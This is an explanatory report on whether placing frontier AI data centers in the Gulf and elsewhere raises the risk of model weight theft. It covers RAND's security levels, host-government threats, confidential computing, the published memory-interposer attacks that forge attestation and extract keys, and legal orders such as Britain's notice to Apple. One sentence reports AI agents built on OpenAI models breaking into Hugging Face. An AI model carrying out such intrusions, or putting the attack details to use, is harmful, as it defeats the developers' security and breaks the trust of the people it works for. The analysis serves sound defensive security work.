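# How placing AI data centers abroad changes the risk that frontier model weights are stolen

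## What is being protected, from whom, and at which foreign sites?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. A few companies, most of them American, train these models and run them for paying customers. Both happen in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. The biggest new ones use as much electricity as a city. The United States is the largest market for data centers, but developers and their partners are now placing some of the newest capacity abroad, especially in the Gulf states.

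Electricity is a large part of the reason companies build AI data centers abroad. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are waiting to connect to the US grid, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), and a new AI campus can wait years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also points to cheap energy, permissive siting rules and money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds. Models also respond faster to users who are near the data center. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers there.

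A data center must hold a model's weights at least while it trains or runs the model. Building data centers abroad can therefore put copies of these very valuable weights in another country.

### A model is a file, and a copy of it is enough

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. They are stored as ordinary data, so an exact copy works as well as the original.

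Developers also save the state of a model at intervals during training, so that a crash does not cost them weeks of work. Such a saved state is a checkpoint. It contains the weights as they stood at that moment and often the extra data needed to resume training, which makes it larger than the bare weights. A checkpoint from late in training should be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and the extra data would help anyone who wanted to train it further. (That is inference from what the files contain. No public case has tested it.)

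*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for RAND, an American research organization, explains that a copy of the weights is enough for a thief because running a model costs far less than training one. Training takes enormous computing power, data and know-how. The report puts the cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a trained model takes only chips and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. Running one on chips cost an estimated sum of under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The need for chips does constrain a thief who wants to run a stolen model at scale, but far less than the need to train one would.

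A thief can also use the model without the developer's supervision. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. It could not do this with a copy on someone else's hardware. Users of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, can strip out the safety constraints. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that whoever stole a closed model could do the same and redistribute the result at scale; nobody could then recall the copies.

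Size is the one property of weights that helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs for exfiltration, which means moving the stolen data out of the system that holds it.

| Speed at which data leaves | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
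| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

At one byte per parameter, every figure in the table halves. The table assumes that the thief gets the full stated speed without interruption, so real thefts over a network would take longer. Still, a gigabit per second is ordinary for a large data center, and at that speed the copying fits within a night shift. At a megabit per second it takes half a year, and the theft has to go unnoticed for that whole time.

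This is why RAND's recommendations for its higher levels of protection include hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the machines that store weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use. Either way, the limits only slow theft over a network. Two terabytes fit on one ordinary drive, which a person could carry out of the building. One difference between foreign and domestic sites is who might be in a position to do that.

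### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Calling weights "secure" means little without saying against whom. RAND supplied a vocabulary for that. Its team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to reach the weights or get closer to them. The team included a vector if it found a real case of its use against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The list is therefore based on expert judgement and on espionage and crime against other targets, not on a record of stolen weights.

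RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the matching class of attacker and every class below it.

| Level | What the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
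| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, able to run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations those states care about most |

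The levels are cumulative, and the top two differ in kind from the rest. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during use so that the machine's operator cannot read it. SL5 requires weight storage on a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a group formed to pursue that goal, published a first draft standard in March 2026.

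To decide which defenses belong at which security level, the experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic protection. By their scores, eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their views on what it takes to stop a top state ranged from "SL3 measures are enough" to "no system could ever present a significant hurdle."

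An attacker can exploit a software bug or a stolen password from any country. But four of RAND's nine categories of attack seem to depend much more on where the machines are: physical access; taps on networks and side channels (unintended leakage through power use, radio emissions or timing); tampering in the supply chain; and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees. This grouping is an inference from RAND's list, not RAND's own. RAND's experts mostly agreed about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on these same four categories, which a foreign location seems most likely to change.

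RAND's analysis of state attackers also says little about the host government, because it mostly assumes that a foreign intelligence service steals the weights in secret. RAND does caution that organizations based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil "will have a significantly harder time securing their weights" than the analysis implies. This caveat is about where a company is based, so applying it to a data center that an American company uses in such a country requires a small further inference.

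Another item on the list, additional and less secure copies, bears directly on foreign sites. If a developer protects the weights well at home but keeps a second copy somewhere less secure, a thief can steal the second copy. A model is therefore about as safe as its least protected copy, and a company's security level means little unless it holds at every site with the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written by independent experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, found that some developers commit to protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3 on RAND's scale, while others make no public commitment. Commitments can also be conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that names RAND's recommendations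 as a source for its security measures but applies those measures only "if and when" the company sees evidence that its models have become proficient at the threats the policy covers. The measures are then supposed to make theft extremely hard for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The assessment gave the policy 0% for quantitative containment thresholds because the policy contained none.

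None of this shows which security level any company has reached, at home or abroad. The commitments do suggest that the gap lies between SL3, which covers threats only up to criminals and insiders, and SL4 or above, where a host state's intelligence service belongs.

### The record of known thefts

Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. No report of a confirmed theft since then has turned up, but that does not rule one out.

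RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. It does not attribute either leak to a state.

Unauthorized use of a model is different from theft of its weights. In an April 2026 incident, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected testers, and reportedly used it regularly, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The article does not report that the group copied the weights. When someone uses a model through somebody's account or interface, the weights stay where they are stored, and the developer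 can shut off access.

The absence of known thefts is very weak evidence that the most capable states have not quietly copied a model and kept it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. Victims may also have no duty to report an attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for better information-sharing requirements after an episode in July 2026 in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. The absence of known thefts is decent evidence against clumsy thefts followed by publication of the weights, because those would be noticed.

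### Three ways a host state can matter

The host state is the country where the data center is located. People who worry about foreign sites often treat several risks as one, even though they require different defenses.

A host government can steal the weights itself. The police, the licensing authorities and perhaps the building's owner, who would normally help protect the weights, then answer to the thief or are the thief. This overlap is unusually close in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the country's largest AI project, as Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* noted in September 2026. His control of G42 is evidence that the government has the means to steal weights, but not that it intends to. The government also has a lot to lose, because its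 AI plans depend on American chips and American partners, and a theft that came to light would endanger its access to both.

A host can instead pass access to another state, and Washington has China in mind. The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters. An October 2026 survey of Gulf AI by the business news outlet EnterpriseAM found the separation incomplete in both main host countries. G42 divested from the Chinese company Huawei, but the Emirati state funds Adia and Mubadala still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. Such links are channels through which AI secrets could reach China, but they are not evidence that any have. A single agency or well-placed official could also pass access without a government decision, and fear of losing American chips might restrain such an official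 less than it restrains the state.

Lastly, a third state can operate on the host's soil without the host's help. The local police and counterintelligence service are then on the defender's side, and the defense depends heavily on how good they are. Foreign services also recruit and intrude in the United States, so a foreign site adds to this threat only to the extent that it makes their work easier. Iran has given a small public sign of interest in a Gulf site. In April 2026 its armed forces issued a video with a map that purported to show where the largest Emirati AI complex was being built, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. But the video was meant to threaten the building, and finding a construction site is much easier than getting into its computers.

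No public record documents any of the three cases for model weights, so all three rest on inference and expert judgement. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM in a discussion of government data that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. The main dispute about foreign sites is how far this holds in practice.

Placing a data center in an allied country does not remove the risk that the host government will steal the weights. Brookings observes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always align with American interests. An ally has less reason to steal, and its security services may be better at keeping others out, but it has the same physical and legal control over a building on its territory as any other host. Brookings also expects the risk to vary with who operates the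 site and what runs on it, so the host country alone is a poor guide to the risk.

### The sites

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, and press accounts often confuse its two parts. The UAE-US AI Campus is the master plan, for up to 5 GW of data centers on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is its first phase, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of $30 billion. The National estimates that this first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use today.

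| Site or program | Who leads it | Capacity | State, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank | 1 GW, of which 200 megawatts (MW) due in 2026 | Under construction |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | G42, with American partners | Up to 4 GW more | On paper, plan under revision |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain, with backing from the Saudi sovereign fund PIF | US approval for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Chip purchases approved in 2025 |
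| Amazon Web Services, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon | No comparable figure | Damaged in March 2026, services still disrupted in September |

Accounts of the first 200 MW differ slightly. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes it as almost finished and quotes an executive of a state AI company who says that work never stopped. In late October 2026, The National still expected it to come online in 2026 but said it was unclear how far the work had got. It seems safe to say that the building is well advanced and that nobody has publicly confirmed it is running.

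Everything beyond the first phase is much less certain. After Iranian missiles and drones hit Gulf states in the spring, Emirati officials began to rethink the single campus. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, and officials are considering air defenses and underground construction. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would reduce what one strike can destroy. But it may also put weights in more buildings, each with its own guards, cables and staff, which would not help against theft because a thief needs only the least protected copy.

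American chips have reached the UAE, according to the latest reports, though earlier reports differ. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced in May 2026 that the first Nvidia shipments had arrived, The National reported in July. No public count of the chips accompanies the ambassador's statement. The same month, a change in US export rules put the UAE alongside close American allies and, according to EnterpriseAM, let eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, equip their Emirati sites without a license.

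Saudi Arabia is pursuing AI data centers through Humain, and public figures for the effort give the number of chips Humain may buy rather than the power capacity of any one site. G42 received approval to buy the same number in 2025. Data from the property firm JLL, which EnterpriseAM takes from Forbes, put the Middle East's existing data center capacity of all kinds at about 1 GW, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned. Most of the capacity under debate therefore does not exist yet, so much of its security can still be designed.

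The foreign sites extend beyond the Gulf, since overseas data centers already deliver AI services to users around the world. An arrangement that doesn't involve AI shows that an allied democracy will sometimes agree to give up its right to enter a data center it hosts. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. But hosting a few racks of backups is a much smaller request than hosting a gigawatt campus, and Marks calls even the smaller request "a big ask."

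Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished Abu Dhabi cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI models. If the cluster runs these models itself, their weights will have to be on site for as long as the service operates.

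## What can a host country's intelligence service do with physical access?

Without local help, a foreign intelligence service that wants weights from a data center in Abu Dhabi mostly has to work through the network, moving terabytes past whoever is watching the traffic. The Emirati service can try that too, but its officers can also go to the machines themselves, because their government controls the land, the police, the power supply and the neighboring buildings.

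This makes an attacker's resources a poorer guide to the threat it poses. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the SL5 draft standard, describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states have a service like that. A host with a much smaller one may still be as dangerous at its own site, because it can skip problems that the larger service has to solve from afar. (This is an inference from what the attacks below need.)

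### What control of the site gives

Data centers regularly admit electricians, cooling technicians and fire inspectors. Another country's intelligence service has to recruit one of these people or plant its own, while the host's service can send a real inspector with valid credentials. Under the SL5 draft standard, anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort to enter the secure area, two cleared people must be present at all times, and the site must log everything a visitor does. These rules should work against a lone inspector. They work less well if a legal order obliges the escorts to step aside, or if the escorts themselves take orders from the host government.

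An attacker needs time with the hardware as well as entry to the building. By published accounts, the hardware attacks described below took between three and 45 minutes, not counting preparation. A burglar might not get that long, but a government can, by clearing the building over a suspected gas leak or by cutting the power and sending in its own engineers. Separately, it may also get at equipment before the site opens.

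Proximity also makes it easier to measure a chip's power draw and radio emissions, which vary with the data the chip processes. These signals fade with distance, so another country's service would have to get its instruments close without anyone noticing, while the host's service can rent the building next door or measure the power line at the substation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for radio shielding around the secure area, dedicated power conditioning to defeat analysis of the power line, shielded racks for the machines that hold weights, and a ban on wireless devices. They leave open how much shielding the racks need and how to isolate the power and cooling that secure areas share.

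In a host state, the local police may well be the people who respond to an alarm, and a fast response is no use if they are working with the intruders. The draft standard takes its response times from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on building rooms for its most sensitive information. Guards have five minutes to respond if the material is out in the open and fifteen if it is in approved locked containers. A running server can't be kept in such a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies.

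An alarm can still alert the developer if the signal reaches a place outside the host's control. The developer can then withhold keys and complain to Washington. That should help deter a covert attempt by a government that depends on American chips, but it would do little against a host that had decided to seize the site openly.

### Why encrypting the stored weights is not enough

Developers can protect against the theft of storage drives at little cost by encrypting weights at rest, which means scrambling the files on the drives. A thief who carries off a drive gets nothing useful without the key.

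A model works by multiplying its inputs by its weights, and today's accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) do this with unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for frontier models. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights to use them, which requires the key. *AI Security Priorities* treats this as the main reason that perimeter security is not enough.

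The key is also small, commonly 256 bits, while the two-terabyte model from the previous section is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Once a host service has copied the encrypted drives, which it can do slowly and perhaps with the building owner's help, it needs only the key to have the whole model. Limits on how fast data can leave the network would not stop it. Key custody (who holds the keys and in which country) therefore matters a great deal. But keeping the keys in the United States protects them only until the developer sends one to a machine abroad.

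### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing, which is meant to hide data in use from the machine's operator, is the industry's main answer to this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current setup, in which an Intel processor works with Nvidia accelerators. Together with the draft standard's account of attestation, it gives roughly this sequence:

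1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which serves as the chip's identity. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature and records what it has loaded.
2. **Isolated memory.** The processor sets aside memory for a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. It encrypts that memory with keys that the operator's own software never has. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protected area to the accelerators and encrypts the links between them and the processor.
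3. **Attestation.** The machine sends the developer a signed report of its hardware and software, with one part from the processor and another from the accelerator. The developer checks the signatures and compares the report with what it expected.
4. **Release of keys.** Only if the report checks out does the developer send the key for the weights. The machine then decrypts them inside the protected area.

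The developer now has to trust Intel and Nvidia but, in principle, nobody at the data center, which seems an excellent trade for an American company operating abroad.

The design has two weak points. The first is that the accelerator's protection depends on the processor's. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the confidential virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it goes to the accelerator and has full power to configure the accelerator, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection. The second is the accelerator's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that weights are unencrypted there even in confidential mode, because encryption would slow down every memory access too much. The chip controls which software can read this memory, but that does not protect the weights from someone who manages to physically tap it.

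### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academic teams published laboratory demonstrations of three attacks on confidential computing. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with older DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
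| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | A machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Attestation keys, and other secret keys from protected programs |

(SGX protects single programs. TDX and the SEV family protect whole virtual machines.)

The attacks all work because server processors encrypt memory *deterministically*, which means that writing the same data to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognize repeated values and work out what they stand for without breaking the encryption. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this by varying the result on every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the amount of memory it could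 encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI servers need a lot of memory, so returning to the old design would be hard.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, manipulates the memory signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical location, which gives access to protected memory. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker could get the necessary access through data center maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance. WireTap reads the memory signals without changing them. SecurityWeek reported in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* that the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers behind it used second-hand electronics, and SC Media reported in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* that they extracted the key within 45 minutes.

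TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on the newer memory and defeats both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation checks. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports that made any machine appear to be a genuine protected one. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting the attestation of an accelerator in a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. One of the programs they deceived in this way was a front end for a language model.

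According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes, and the attacker must also compromise the server's operating system kernel. A host service may be able to do this with the site operator's help if the operator administers that system, but it must carry out a second break-in if the developer does.

The low prices, which got a lot of attention, mainly change the threat from a single technician or a small criminal group. They change little for states, because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, which any intelligence service could pay. For states, it matters more that the attack extracted the key from a machine with every update installed, and that no update will fix the vulnerability.

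### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks and that it would not file an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that an integrity mode on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on that later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

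This position is reasonable for vendors whose customers trust their cloud provider to guard the building, but it leaves developers at foreign sites exposed to the attacker they worry about. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) cannot alter the encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) also concludes that the fix requires new hardware.

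For now, some services check that a protected machine is in a known, secure data center, or accept only particular processors from a list. *TEE Anchor* also argues that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist these attacks better, since someone has to install the interposer by hand. That holds for a data center in Virginia, but in a host country it assumes that the guards will keep out their own government, which is the point in dispute. A list of approved processors still helps somewhat, because the thief has to extract a key from a processor on the list rather than from one bought elsewhere.

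### What this means for a model spread over many accelerators

None of the three teams stole the weights of a large model or read an accelerator's memory. How far their results apply to such attacks depends on which part of the system an attacker targets.

An interposer that reads weights as they pass through one server's main memory would usually capture only part of a large model, because the model is spread over many accelerators. If the two-terabyte model runs on 64 accelerators in eight servers, each server needs only about 250 gigabytes of it, so an interposer in one server would miss the other seven-eighths. The TEE.fail equipment could also watch only one memory channel out of at least 16. To collect the whole model, a thief would have to bug several servers and keep the bugs running without errors, or catch one server as it loads different parts over time. A host service could perhaps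 manage that, but it is a much bigger job than the demonstrations.

Spreading the model out gives far less protection against a forged attestation. If one key unlocks the whole file, an attacker with a copy of the encrypted file needs only one impostor machine to get the key from the developer. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) had already noted that an attacker who defeats attestation could set up a counterfeit protected machine and collect tenants' secrets. The developer can make this harder by encrypting each part of the model under its own key, releasing each key only to a listed machine, and investigating any machine that restarts or requests its key a second time. No public demonstration has tested a frontier developer's system for releasing keys, so the claim that this attack would work against one is an inference from what TEE.fail did to smaller services.

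Tapping the accelerator's memory would yield unencrypted weights. But this memory sits in the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer, so the attack would probably take laboratory work on each accelerator. Unlimited time alone with the hardware would matter most for this kind of attack.

The evidence has two other gaps. The three teams attacked Intel and AMD processors, but the US approvals for the Gulf count capacity in Nvidia GB300 chips, which come with Nvidia's own processor. The teams' results therefore don't show how well a GB300 system would withstand such attacks. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined confidential mode on groups of up to eight Blackwell accelerators. It left the network links between servers to future work, though a model that spans several servers also depends on them.

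### Side channels from AI hardware

An attacker who can't open the server might still learn something from outside it through side channels, though the evidence for this is thinner. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich that draws on 21 experts, says today's AI hardware is likely poorly defended against such attacks. It also says independent researchers find the hardware difficult to study because the designs are secret. A shortage of published attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the hardware is safe. According to the report, data centers outside the West are likely to be especially vulnerable to attacks in general.

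Published work shows that AI hardware leaks information, but it falls well short of extracting frontier weights. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the way an AI unit inside Intel processors saves power. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many specialized parts, the researchers could identify with 100% accuracy which part the model had chosen, which reveals something about the inputs and the model's behavior. Joshua Kalyanapu, the first author, said in AlphaGalileo's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* that the attack does not steal the model itself.

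In a more direct result on a different kind of chip, researchers recovered all the parameters of a model from an AMD-Xilinx accelerator despite its encryption, according to Conference Intel's *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, a third-party summary of their paper. The result makes it hard to argue that complexity alone protects a chip. But the accelerator is far smaller than the chips in an AI data center, so the result doesn't show that the same method could steal a trillion parameters.

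A side channel that leaks one useful bit per second would take a little over four minutes to reveal a 256-bit key and about 500,000 years to reveal the two-terabyte model. A host service with an antenna next door would therefore probably do far better to go after encryption keys than the weights. IAPS also gives encryption keys as its example of what side channels reveal.

Shielding is the standard defense, and it is much easier to build in than to add later. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses buildings that already exist, but for the purpose of verifying future AI treaties, where inspectors need to intercept nearly all communication that leaves the chips.

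### Accelerators that resist tampering

If guards and walls can't keep out a host state's intelligence service, the remaining option is an accelerator chip that protects its contents even from someone with physical possession of it. Thiergart and colleagues propose that such an accelerator should have its own root of trust and control who can read its memory, regardless of what the rest of the server does. It should encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators. It should also detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the computing cores, and perhaps erase the data in response.

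Current products fall short of this. The draft standard's main example is Nvidia's Blackwell, which relies on the processor's confidential computing to isolate memory and verify code, and TEE.fail broke that layer. The draft also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which the vendors' replies confirmed.

It also identifies a gap unrelated to interposers. A compromised server could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, counters this by having the accelerator check the whole sequence of tasks. Its design also means the developer doesn't have to trust the processor. The alternative is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of them leaks the weights. This needs no help from chipmakers, but it makes the software more complicated.

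*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical measure, a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights, do all the computing inside, and have only a narrow interface for questions and answers. It would have no operating system to attack. Banks and other companies already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those contain fairly simple chips, while this one would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI accelerator. Existing certification standards for tamper resistance also don't explicitly cover attacks by states. The module is mainly for running models, so it would not protect a site that trains them. Someone with enough access to the answers could also still train an imitation of the model.

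None of this is available yet as a complete product. *AI Security Priorities* cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against state-level attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, and expects the full module to be several years from production. The SL5 Task Force wants top-level protection to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but says it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. It also warns that chipmakers need years to add such features, so developers have to request them while a chip is still being designed. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus will almost certainly open with accelerators whose makers rely on site security to prevent physical attacks.

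## Can a host government legally demand the weights?

A host government may be able to obtain model weights without breaking into a data center, because it can serve a company with an order and prosecute whoever refuses. Brookings warns that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and it plans to map how these powers vary by country.

No host government is publicly known to have ordered a company to hand over a frontier model's weights. The nearest precedents concern emails, phone messages and backups, so most conclusions about weights are inferences. American regulators have issued orders that cover trained models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. However, deleting a model is very different from handing it to an intelligence service.

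### Four powers and who has to obey them

The effect of an order depends heavily on who receives it. The landlord may own the building but hold no data. The operator runs the machines and may have administrative access to them, and an individual employee may have a working login. The developer's local subsidiary may have neither files nor keys, but it has a bank account, and directors whom the state can fine or arrest.

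| Power | Does it reach weights? | Who has to comply | Do keys held abroad defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to hand over data | Yes if the law covers any stored data; doubtful if it covers only communications or customer records | Whoever holds or controls the data, usually the operator or the subsidiary | Yes against a landlord or operator without keys; not against a developer the state can punish |
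| Order to weaken or bypass encryption | Indirectly, by making the weights readable for a later order | The company that controls the encryption | No, if that company can change the system |
| Search and seizure | Yes, along with the drives and servers that hold them | The landlord or operator has to let officers in; nobody has to hand anything over | Yes for drives; much less for a running machine that already has the key |
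| Secrecy order | No, but it removes the warning | Anyone who receives it, including employees | No |

(The table is an inference from how such laws usually work. Individual statutes differ.)

Keeping the decryption key outside the host country is a good legal defense against orders to people inside it. An operator that has never had the key can truthfully answer that it has only encrypted files. The host government must then turn to the developer's head office, where executives can refuse, call their lawyers and tell the US government. The developer decides whether to hand over the key, though refusing may still lead to fines on its subsidiary or the loss of its license.

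A secrecy order can take that decision away from the developer. If the host government orders the operator to admit government engineers and keep the visit secret, the developer would see nothing wrong and keep releasing keys to machines the engineers had opened. Attestation might not reveal the tampering, because the TEE.fail attack can forge it on some processors. A contract requiring the operator to report every government demand would not help much, because local criminal law normally overrides a contract.

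### The British order to Apple

Britain is the best-documented case of a close ally compelling access. Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional feature that encrypts iCloud data with keys stored only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had served Apple with a *technical capability notice*. Such a notice, under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a company to keep the ability to hand over readable data, though the government still needs a warrant to collect any.

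Apple stopped offering ADP to new British users the same month. It appears to have complied with the notice by withdrawing the feature, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) describes the order as covering Apple's users worldwide, and Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* lists a court filing that says the same.

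American pressure seemed to work in August 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. EFF, an American digital-rights group, noted that this order was allegedly limited to British users. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that the US government was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order.

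Apple had meanwhile gone to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025). The Home Office still would not confirm or deny that the notice existed, and Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in February 2026 in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026).

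The tribunal took the opposite view on 19 November 2026, when its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful. A hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027, under a second claim that Apple filed in July 2026 after the tribunal dismissed its first because circumstances had changed. The notice remains in force for now, and British users still cannot use ADP, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

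Apple was in a better position to resist than a model developer would be. It did not have the keys, so the government needed it to change its product, and Apple could withdraw the product instead. A developer could not claim that it was unable to comply, because it has the keys to its own weights. To do the equivalent of withdrawing ADP, it would have to remove its models from the data center.

The case also shows that secrecy rules can restrict what a company tells its home government. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Apple asked Britain for permission to discuss the matter with the American government. Britain let it brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but forbade it to go into further detail with Congress. A developer under a similar order might be able to alert the White House but not the lawmakers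 who oversee AI exports.

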